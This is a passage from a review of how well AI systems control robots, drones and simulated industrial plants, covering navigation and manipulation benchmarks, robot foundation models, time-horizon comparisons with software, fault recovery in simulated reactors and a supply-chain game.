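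GPT-5's software horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Even if every errand took people the full 15 minutes, a 30% success rate would put its errand horizon below 6 minutes by METR's formula (with β at 0.6), less than a twentieth of its software horizon. The real gap is probably wider, because someone in the building could deliver the butter much faster than someone steering a robot through a web page.

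Later tests use other robots, so their scores can't be added to this series, but some of the skills have clearly improved. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a simulator test from November 2026, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Models have improved less at asking for missing information. On Scale Labs' digital test of whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it, GPT-6 Astra scores 65 and the leader, Meta's Muse Wonder, scores 80.

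### From walking speeds to joint forces

Berman and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared twelve models across several robots and levels of control. The robots included a simulated arm, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, and a four-legged Unitree Go2, both simulated and real. The average score across most of the tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

At the highest level of control, the model received images from the four-legged robot's camera and set its walking and turning speeds, while a pretrained program moved the legs. The eleven tasks included mazes, searches and finding the way home after the markers had disappeared. Overall scores (out of 100) rose between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stayed about level through Opus 4.7, and rose again with Mythos Preview, which scored 54, compared with a best of 40 for Opus 4.6. Although overall scores were about level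 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, scores for noticing and correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, and scores for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%.

Controlling the arm directly was much harder. The model had to specify each movement of the gripper in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Several models never completed a task, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). However, newer models usually got further before failing.

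Controlling individual joints was harder still. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model generated its next command. Even with these pauses, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Models did better when they wrote a program to control the joints, and the best programs kept the four-legged robot balanced for the whole test, which lasted nearly two seconds.

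On simple balancing problems, much of the improvement between model generations came from retries. Most models did about equally well on the first attempt, but the newer ones learned more from their failures. This kind of progress would help less in a plant, where nobody can reset the equipment and try again.

How a model receives information could matter more than which model it is. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the camera image to read the object and distance at that point, its success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%, a far larger gain than all the progress in direct arm control since Opus 4. Telling the models which way the walking robot was facing improved every configuration, while extra thinking time made little difference for most models. A large part of the constant k between software and physical horizons may therefore come from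 poor information about the surroundings, which engineers can fix separately. A control room already supplies much of this information as numbers.

Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise MolmoAct, a robot foundation model. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse under every language model than it did alone. Mythos Preview worsened the results more than Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts. There were only 36 attempts per model, but the pattern is relevant to plants, where automatic controllers already handle routine operation and a supervisor is most useful when they fail. An AI supervisor that also interferes when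 the controllers are working could easily do more harm than good.

There were too few trials on the real robot to give success rates. All the models failed to complete a lap of an office corridor, usually because they missed a turn or acted as if they had already made it. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it.

### Programming a robot dog and a drone

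Models can also write a robot's software in advance instead of steering it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a day to make its robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

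Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed incorrect advice online and gave up on the easiest method. The organizers gave that team a hint, so the results probably understate how much Claude helped with this step. The team without Claude was faster at some other tasks, such as writing a program to steer the dog. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't separate the effect of Claude from differences between the people. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have been unusually disruptive.

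Before its August 2025 experiment with a robot dog, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 alone on the tasks, and the model could not even connect to the dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase in which Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. Both human teams in the 2025 experiment had completed four of the tasks, which took 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 completed the same four in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials.

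In ten months, the models went from failing at the first step to doing most of the work about 19 times faster than people assisted by the earlier model. But this work consisted of finding the right software library, reading sensor data and writing programs, which is close to what METR measures. Opus 4.7 still failed at the one task that depended on touching something. It could move the robot dog behind the ball and knock the ball, but it couldn't correct for where the ball rolled. A person can learn to do this with a hand controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball.

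In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models write code for a small drone that has to find a person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts, simulated each one, and tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The baseline was code that the company's engineers had written with AI help. Newer models did steadily better on every part. In the best of ten runs, Fable 5 reached the baseline on four of the five parts, but on average it did so on three. Models' average performance reached a given level about six months after their best runs did.

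On the remaining part, building a map of the office from video, the best result was a little under half of the standard. When Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Fable 5's code on a real drone, the drone followed a person better than it did with the engineers' version, but errors in the map made it fly at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Averaging the five parts would make the system look nearly finished, even though it could not get from one room to the next.

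Andon Labs had models write code instead of steering the drone step by step. In the discussion under *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, which introduced the benchmark, the team explains that step-by-step commands made the drone too slow to follow anyone and that models were "really bad at this." Being better at programming doesn't help a model much with step-by-step steering. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models can navigate a drone well when they steer it directly, but often break the rules of the task or fail to end it correctly.

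Anthropic sells Claude and also warns about the risks of powerful AI, and showing rapid progress with robots helps it do both. That is a reason to be cautious about its choice of demonstrations, though its reports describe the failures in detail.

### The jump in direct control

Results at the lower levels of control improved with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it briefly topped RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialized robot foundation models, by specifying gripper positions itself. But it has to pause for seconds between movements to reason, which rules out most real tasks. The roboticists Williams interviewed disagreed about whether such models will replace specialized ones, and one called Astra "not very useful" for now.

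Viral videos of Astra painting or slicing cucumbers are poor evidence because the number of failed attempts is unknown. Success counts are more useful. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl with a real arm in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Even with such small samples, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's joints at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds.

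Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. When Astra chose the movements from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it worked from text descriptions and could only pick from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. More abstract control is therefore not always easier, because a text description can leave out visual details the model needs. Each episode cost about $5.

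Good tools can still matter more than a better model. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes a system that lets a model request depth and distance measurements. With those tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 77.8% of the tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the kitchen tasks that Anthropic used, while Astra completed 61.1% with camera images alone.

By November, models were controlling a whole humanoid in simulation. For each task, Artificial Analysis gave each model five practice episodes, let it keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then scored it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models together succeeded in only five of 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into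 the washing machine. Soft cloth and awkward grasps remain hard, as one would expect from the shortage of manipulation data.

### Robot gains compared with software gains

METR's formula allows a rough comparison of these gains with progress in software. If a model's success rate on fixed tasks rises from p₁ to p₂, its horizon grows by this many doublings:

doublings = (logit(p₂) − logit(p₁)) / β

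The table applies this with β at 0.6 and treats scores with partial credit as success rates. The software column uses METR's horizons for the same models, with two exceptions. For Opus 4, it uses the horizon of OpenAI's o3, which came out at about the same time. For GPT-6 Astra, it uses the reported work week (40 hours).

| Robot test | Models | Score | Robot doublings | Software doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
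| Most of the Anthropic suite | Opus 4 to Mythos Preview | 0.115 to 0.389 | 2.6 | at least 3.1 |
| Navigation | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | about level | about 0 | 1.3 |
| Navigation | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 40 to 54 | 0.9 | at least 0.4 |
| Direct arm control | Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra | 5.5% to 61.1% | 5.5 | at most 1.3 |

Across most of the Anthropic suite, robot ability grew on average at nearly the same pace as software ability. Navigation, which this average excludes, did not improve from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the software horizon more than doubled. Direct arm control later improved far faster than software. A different value of β would scale all the robot figures together without making them more even. The arm-control row is the least reliable, because its two scores come from different sets of tasks and different control programs. METR's horizons for Opus 4.5 and Opus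 4.6 are also uncertain enough that the true software gain between them could be much smaller.

An index that combines several robot benchmarks has also risen unevenly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the best robot controller by its odds of outperforming π0, Physical Intelligence's robot model. Those odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over that year, then to 43% over the following three months. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, says that robot skill is now improving faster than coding. However, three months is a short period for estimating a trend, and two model families dominated it.

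The sudden rise may also be partly an artifact, because the index tracks only the leading system. Specialized controllers led until general language models overtook them this autumn. Language models could have been improving quickly and smoothly for years from a very low level, and the index would still have turned sharply upward only once they took the lead. The flat stretch in Anthropic's navigation scores is evidence against perfectly smooth progress, but those scores cover only one company's models and one kind of task.

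Amelia Michael's threshold argument predicts a jump like this after a long period of weak coupling. But the jump would not be evidence of transfer from software if OpenAI had trained Astra on robot data. Williams traces the interest in Astra's robotics to its unusual skill at 3D modeling, which suggests that better spatial reasoning mattered more than better programming. Anthropic attributes the gains in Project Fetch to general scaling and says it made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

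Comparing models of similar age also suggests that coding ability alone is not enough to predict how well a model directs robots. On Scale Labs' test of understanding large codebases, GPT-6 Astra scores 59.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 60.0, each plus or minus about five points. On the simulated humanoid, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, score 71.0 and 57.5. The updates may have changed how the two models compare, and with only ten episodes per task, chance could have affected the humanoid scores considerably. Still, coding scores would be little help to a company choosing between these two models to direct robots.

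## Tests of robots trained to act on their own

The language models in those experiments had little or no practice with the robot. Developers train robot foundation models on movement, and often on the same task the robot will later face. Tests of these models show how good AI gets at low-level control when it is trained for the job. They are also the most likely source of a series of scores on the same tasks, which could be used to measure the rate of progress. Software has such a series, but robotics so far does not.

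### From demonstrations to practice

Training starts with people steering robots by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Developers pool recordings from many tasks and robots, and train one model to predict the next movements from the images and a written instruction. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence does this. The company's model combines a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with a component of 860 million parameters that produces joint commands 50 times a second. It learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The human labor needed for demonstrations is the main reason robot data is scarce. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI finds that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% as much computing power as frontier models in other fields.

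To teach a robot a new job, developers usually fine-tune its model, which means training it further on demonstrations of that job. A hundred demonstrations may be enough for putting a mug on a coaster. Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot to lace shoes, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team, is an unusually careful test of whether broad pretraining is worthwhile. It compares models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with models trained from scratch on a single task. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, put the number of simulated trials at 47,000. The people running the real trials did not know which model was in control,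 and they matched each starting scene to a picture overlaid on the camera view.

After fine-tuning, the pretrained models did at least as well as the specialists on all three familiar tasks the team tested on real robots, and on 15 of 16 in simulation. They were clearly better on only 3 of those 16 under normal conditions, but on 10 of 16 when conditions differed from those in training. On new simulated tasks, they needed less than 30% as many demonstrations as the specialists to reach the same performance. Without fine-tuning, they never clearly beat the specialists on real robots and sometimes did worse, though an error in processing the training data may have contributed. Performance also rose steadily when the team pretrained the same design on more data, as expected if data is the main limit.

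However, a model that copies people can at best do as well as they did, and small errors lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots for shops, addresses these problems the way Amin and colleagues do, by letting the robot practice.

In this method the robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. An attempt of 200 seconds contains 10,000 joint commands, so one mark at the end gives very little information about any of them. A second model therefore learns to predict from the camera images how many more steps the robot needs to finish. The advantage A of a stretch of N steps is the number of steps it saved:

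A = (predicted steps left before) − (predicted steps left after) − N

If the prediction falls from 500 to 420 over 50 steps, the advantage A is 30, so the robot progressed faster than expected. The developers then retrain the robot's model on all the attempts, good and bad, and label each movement by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When they deploy the robot, they instruct the model to produce movements with the above-threshold label.

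This does address sparse feedback, but it depends on hundreds of attempts that each end within minutes. For T-shirts and shorts, one round of practice took 300 attempts of up to 200 seconds each, or at most 17 robot-hours. For assembling cardboard boxes, a round took 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or at most 160 robot-hours, and an expert made corrections during 360 of them. People also had to judge the results and reset the scenes.

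Practice on the robot roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. The final model succeeded about 90% of the time or more on everything except the most varied laundry, and it reached 97% on one T-shirt under strict rules. Getting from 90% to 99% would require halving the failure rate another 3.3 times. Amin and colleagues report two rounds of practice per task, too few to tell whether the failure rate would keep halving.

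### Which tasks work outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. They left out scripted and remote-controlled machines, which make up most industrial robots.

| Grade | Tasks | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In production | Picking mixed items in warehouses; underwater inspection | Over 99% reliability for picking, according to roboticists |
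| Pilot | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building | Paid deliveries in small zones |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | 95% on packages in a one-hour video; 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder clothes |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | 83% at threading shoelaces; water poured on leaves and floor |
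| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | A robot holds the planks while a person drives the screws |

The top and bottom of this table differ mostly in how much the surroundings vary and how much error the task allows. A robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse operators can arrange bins to suit the robot, but homes change every day. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and advise against assuming it without a demonstration. They are less worried about speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day.

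The time a task takes a person, which METR's curve uses as its measure, does little to explain these grades. Turning a key takes a person a few seconds, but robots still do it only in the laboratory. Underwater vehicles run commercial inspections that last up to two hours. A single time horizon for "robots" would average over differences that have little to do with task length.

A long run can also overstate a robot's time horizon. DYNA Robotics had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at a success rate of 99.4% and about 60% of human speed. METR's rule counts this as one short task repeated 850 times. Each napkin took the robot about 102 seconds and would take a person about one minute, so the run shows a one-minute horizon at 99.4% reliability for one uniform item. That is still impressive, given that a software agent with a 40-hour horizon may manage only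 about 12 minutes at 99%. But the software figure covers a wide range of tasks, and nobody trained the agent on each of them beforehand.

### The robot olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, set 15 household tasks, one each for bronze, silver and gold in five events. Learning from demonstrations was the method that worked at the time, and Holson chose tasks that he thought would force roboticists to go beyond it. Physical Intelligence followed in December with *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), having only fine-tuned its latest model.

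| Event | What the robots did |
|---|---|
| Doors | Went through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) |
| Laundry | Turned a sock inside out (silver); folded an inside-out T-shirt (bronze) |
| Tools | Used a key (gold); made a peanut butter sandwich (silver); cleaned a window (bronze) |
| Fingertips | Used a dog-waste bag (silver); peeled an orange, but with a tool that the rules forbid |
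| Wet work | Washed a greasy pan (gold); cleaned peanut butter off fingers (silver); wiped a countertop (bronze) |

On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data, and the sock task needed about eight. The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had no pretraining on robots. It never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average, so general knowledge of everyday objects did not make up for the lack of experience in moving them.

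Because Holson picked the tasks, the result is more informative than most company videos, though the company still ran its own trials. A success rate near 50% would put the robots' horizon near the typical task length, probably a few minutes at most. The robots had trained on each task, so this horizon differs from the one METR measures.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six, because he had expected a much longer wait for even a demonstration of something useful in a home. He also warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Starting from nine hours of data, two such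 steps would require 900 hours for a single task.

Robots may be starting to need less task-specific data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that matches fine-tuned specialists on many tasks and shows the first signs of combining old skills to do new ones. It enabled one type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that type. If pretraining keeps replacing task-specific data, Holson's factor of ten will prove too pessimistic. But when Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to customers in October 2026, it invited them to upload their own data and fine-tune the models, so robots evidently still need to be prepared for particular sites.

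The tasks also remain short. In January 2026 Holson published a harder set of tasks, and Understanding AI notes that neither of the two he called "long horizon" took longer than five minutes. In March, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. If the ten minutes are the robot's time, and the robot is three to ten times slower than a person, they amount to one to three minutes of human work.

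### Why robotics has no trend line

An evaluator can test an image classifier on a fixed set of pictures. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that this fails for robots because each movement changes what the robot sees next, small errors add up, and a good controller recovers from them. Evaluators therefore need either real robots or a simulator, which doesn't fully match reality.

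Real-robot trials are slow, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest real-robot comparison described here, with 5,699 head-to-head tests at 124 sites. It took 41 days and up to 30 full-time operators, at about 280 runs a day. METR's software tasks need no physical reset between runs. Safety concerns also cut some robot tests short, and the evaluators stopped one model after a single attempt at a drawer and another after nine attempts at a microwave.

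Small samples make progress hard to detect. With 50 trials per model on one task, as at Toyota, and the usual standards for statistical error and power, a model that succeeds half the time has to improve to about 76% for the test to reliably detect the difference. By METR's formula with β at 0.6, that improvement equals almost two doublings of the time horizon. A single-task test of this size could therefore miss half a year of improvement in a robot model, even if it improved at the software rate.

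Hardware causes a different problem, because the score measures the robot and the model together. Physical Intelligence could not attempt the gold-medal laundry task because its robot's gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve. A narrower gripper might raise the score with no change in the AI. Joint design, camera placement and heat buildup also affect scores, so a study of score trends would have to hold these factors fixed or measure their effects.

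Much of the public evidence is demonstrations that companies chose to release, often edited and sped up. Large robot makers have little to gain from a public contest they might lose. Even honest developers can choose among dozens of simulated benchmarks, each favoring somewhat different methods.

### What the shared leaderboards show

Researchers have tried to solve the selection problem by letting outsiders pick the tests. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions ran pairs of models on the same type of robot arm, making more than 600 comparisons of seven models. The system ranks models from head-to-head results, as chess ratings do, and needs no fixed set of tasks. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports gaming by some teams, which volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete the comparisons assigned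 to them. The article finds no clear winner across leaderboards and notes that older models, especially π0.5 from April 2025, keep their rankings far longer than old language models do.

Nguyen and colleagues extended the approach in September and October 2026 to four types of robot and eight AI systems. In one part of the study, evaluators in homes, offices, factories and food courts made up tasks on the spot, and the models had no task-specific training. None of the eight succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Models succeeded 30.7% of the time on the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% of the time on those rated hardest.

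In 901 direct comparisons with robot foundation models, general language models got further on the task in 394 and less far in 265. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by an average of 11 to 12 percentage points of task progress, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. By late 2026, the best general models performed at least as well as the specialized ones in settings new to both, without the robot pretraining that had looked indispensable a year earlier. If this continues, robot ability would depend more closely on general AI progress, though both kinds of model still have low success rates.

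In the other part, each robot foundation model received the same 100 demonstrations for each of 20 fixed tasks. The best model now averaged 82% on a low-cost single arm, 84% on a research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. No model ever completed any of the humanoid's five tasks. Holson's warning applies to the high scores, because the team recorded the demonstrations with the same robot and in the same surroundings as the tests, conditions that Hogarth and colleagues would call a kind learning environment.

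How consistently the models rank across robots bears on whether physical skill has a common factor. Their rankings on the four robots had a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, of 0.24, which is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about zero. Without the humanoid, the average correlation rises to about 0.27. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between digital benchmarks. Part of this difference comes from study design, because Epoch compared models of widely different ability, while this study compared five broadly similar models on five tasks per robot. Even so, a factory that chose a model by its score on one robot could easily have picked a poor one for another.

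### Repeated scores on fixed tasks

An arena of this kind can't show a trend by itself. Each of the 5,699 comparisons used a different task, so next year's success rate will depend on which tasks are used then. A single figure can't show a trend either. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites one such figure from Stanford's AI Index, an 88% failure rate on household tasks.

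*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) set up a shared evaluation that includes Table30, a fixed set of tasks. Table30 provides the closest thing to a series of results over time on real robots. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, which collects benchmark results, lists success rates of 9% for π0 (released in October 2024), 17.7% for π0.5 (released in April 2025) and 37.3% for DM0 (result from February 2026).

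METR's formula turns the rise from 9% to 37.3% into 3.0 doublings over about 15.5 months if β is 0.6, or one doubling every five months. That looks remarkably like software. But nobody has measured β for these tasks, and the answer depends on it completely:

| Assumed β | Doublings | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.6 months |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.2 months |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 10.4 months |

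The range runs from faster than the recent software trend to slower than the original one. Three models is also a very small sample, and DM0's developers could prepare for the benchmark, which did not exist when the other two models came out.

Results were different on other fixed sets of tasks. In the tests with 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 still outperformed several models from 2026 on two of the three types of arm in October 2026. On those two arms, the best score among the five models had not improved in a year and a half, though the study did not include newer systems such as π0.7. NVIDIA runs a fixed set of simulated tasks called RoboLab, whose rankings agree well with those from RoboArena. In one group of RoboLab tasks, π0 succeeded in 6.4% of trials, its variant π0-FAST in 23.3%, and the newer GR00T N1.6 in 10.0%. Scores on Playground's five benchmarks jumped after a year of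 slow progress.

None of these series is good enough to support an estimate of a doubling time. They show that the best robots can now do many things they could not in 2024, but the estimated rate of improvement depends on the benchmark, which developers took part and an unmeasured slope. The 20 tasks with public demonstrations could start a proper series if someone tests new models on them with unchanged robots. To express the result as a time horizon, the evaluators would also have to time people on the same tasks.

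## Simulated plants, supply chains and shops

Supervisory decisions, such as choosing a set-point, placing an order or setting a price, don't require handling objects, so software ability should carry over to them more easily than to other physical operations. Researchers have mostly tested language models on these decisions in simulators. A good result in a simulator doesn't show whether the model would do as well with real equipment or customers, or whether a conventional controller or ordering rule would do better at almost no cost.

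### From alarm to recovery in a simulated plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested language models on the operator's job of recovering from a fault. One of their two simulated plants is a stirred reactor, with a cooling jacket that removes the heat of the reaction. Suppose the cooling surfaces slowly foul. The coolant valve opens to its limit, and the temperature keeps rising. The system then works as follows:

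1. A conventional monitoring program compares the sensor readings with statistics from normal operation, raises the alarm and names the fault.
2. A language model receives the part of the plant's description that concerns this fault, including the operating states and the permitted moves between them. It chooses a state to aim for.
3. A second language-model agent proposes set-points for temperature, liquid level and inflow. The remedy here is to cut the inflow, so that the reaction gives off less heat and the plant makes less product.
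4. A simulator tries out the proposal with the same fault present.
5. A program with fixed rules checks the simulated outcome against safety limits and a maximum recovery time.
6. If the proposal fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times. After that a conventional safety routine takes over, and the run counts as a failure.
7. If the proposal passes, the plant's existing controllers receive the new set-points and move the valves and pumps.

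The other plant fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth, and the models choose which pumps and valves to switch on. Vyas and colleagues tested each of two small OpenAI models, released about nine months apart, ten times on each fault.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump, clog or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
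| Mixing: faulty sensor | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: stuck cooling valve | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-4.1-mini took a little over two seconds per decision. Including the simulation and checks, a whole run took 33 seconds on average in the mixing plant and 52 seconds in the reactor. That is fast enough for many batch processes, but not for equipment that needs a response in milliseconds.

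The newer model succeeded in 78 of 80 runs, and the older one in 64. By METR's formula with β at 0.6, that gain equals 3.8 doublings of the time horizon, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.3. Software horizons doubled about twice in nine months at the pace METR measured from 2023. The result is compatible with the software rate carrying over, but it is a weak test because β is a guess and the runs provide less evidence than 80 independent ones would, since nearly all of the older model's failures came from three of the eight faults.

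A simple lookup might have done as well in the mixing plant. The plant description already listed the right pumps and valves for each operating state, and GPT-4o-mini's failures with the weakened pump came from switching on an extra pump that was not on the list. The same group, in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), advises against using a language model where a rule base already captures the problem or where the possible faults are few. A language model would be most useful for faults that nobody anticipated, but the simulator is the weakest safeguard there because it can check a remedy only for faults that someone has already modeled.

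Vyas and colleagues name other limits. The models did not have to diagnose the fault, which is often the hard part of an operator's job. Someone has to build the plant description, usually from scattered drawings and lists. Both plants are small, and the study assumes that the simulator matches the plant. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) reports similar limits for production systems, including a continued need for people to step in when safety is at stake.

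### The same heaters in simulation and on a bench

An earlier experiment measured the simulation gap directly. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had GPT-3.5 set the power of two small laboratory heaters to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan blew on one of them. They then repeated the task on a digital twin, a simulator built to match the heaters. They compared GPT-3.5 with a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which corrects according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

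| Average temperature error (degrees) | Digital twin | Real heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 1.03 |

The PID controller had a lower error than the model both in simulation and on real heaters. Both controllers did worse on the real heaters, but the model's error was only about a third larger than the PID controller's there, compared with nearly three times as large in simulation. Simulation results can therefore be misleading about how two controllers compare, as well as about how good each one is. The exact ratios are unreliable, though, because room conditions and starting temperatures varied, which made the physical trials hard to reproduce.

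Part of the gap arose because the real heaters kept heating while the model worked out its next command, whereas the simulated ones paused. The model's readings went out of date, it needed more corrections, and its average response took 34 seconds instead of 12. A software agent rarely has this problem because a code file doesn't change while the agent reasons.

On the digital twin, the newer models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse than GPT-3.5, with average errors of 0.82 and 1.29 degrees. Some mistakes were in basic physics, such as ignoring heat lost to the room. In one example, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. This task is close to low-level control, and there seems little reason to give it to a language model when a PID controller is cheaper, faster and more accurate.

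### Maintenance and monitoring

Much of the work around a plant is finding things out, such as which chiller is drifting, how it has failed before and when to schedule a repair. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM, tests AI agents on this work with more than 140 questions that people wrote from real industrial situations. To answer them, an agent has to choose among specialized helper agents and retrieve data from a simulated sensor system. Users have submitted over 500 agents.

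*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios in six areas. Failures cluster around counting items across documents, combining data from several sources, and following connections between pieces of equipment that the files imply but don't state. Once someone has organized the data, a conventional database query can do all of this exactly. Some of the agents' errors may therefore come more from how a plant stores its records than from the models, and a better model would be an expensive way to fix them. The benchmark also doesn't test operation, because the agent only answers questions and changes nothing in the plant.

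### The beer game

Supply chains add delays and other decision-makers. Business schools have used the beer game to teach both since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week every player decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. Shipments take about two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill.

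Small changes in demand grow as they move up the supply chain, an effect called the bullwhip effect. Suppose weekly beer sales rise from 4 cases to 8, and each player orders the new amount plus the size of the increase, to rebuild stock. The retailer orders 8 + 4 = 12. The wholesaler sees orders rise from 4 to 12 and orders 12 + 8 = 20. By the same rule, the distributor orders 36 and the factory brews 68. Production has risen 17-fold in response to a doubling of demand. When the beer arrives, everyone has too much and stops ordering.

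Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put copies of one language model in all four roles in a simulated supply chain. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 university classes. Older models' costs were roughly twice the students'. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, released about a year later, cut costs by 70%, to a third below the students'. With aids such as a budget limit and shared demand information, the best setup's costs were up to 80% lower than the student teams'.

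| Model without extra help | Average cost | Most expensive of 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on simulated supply chains | 952 | 1,353 |

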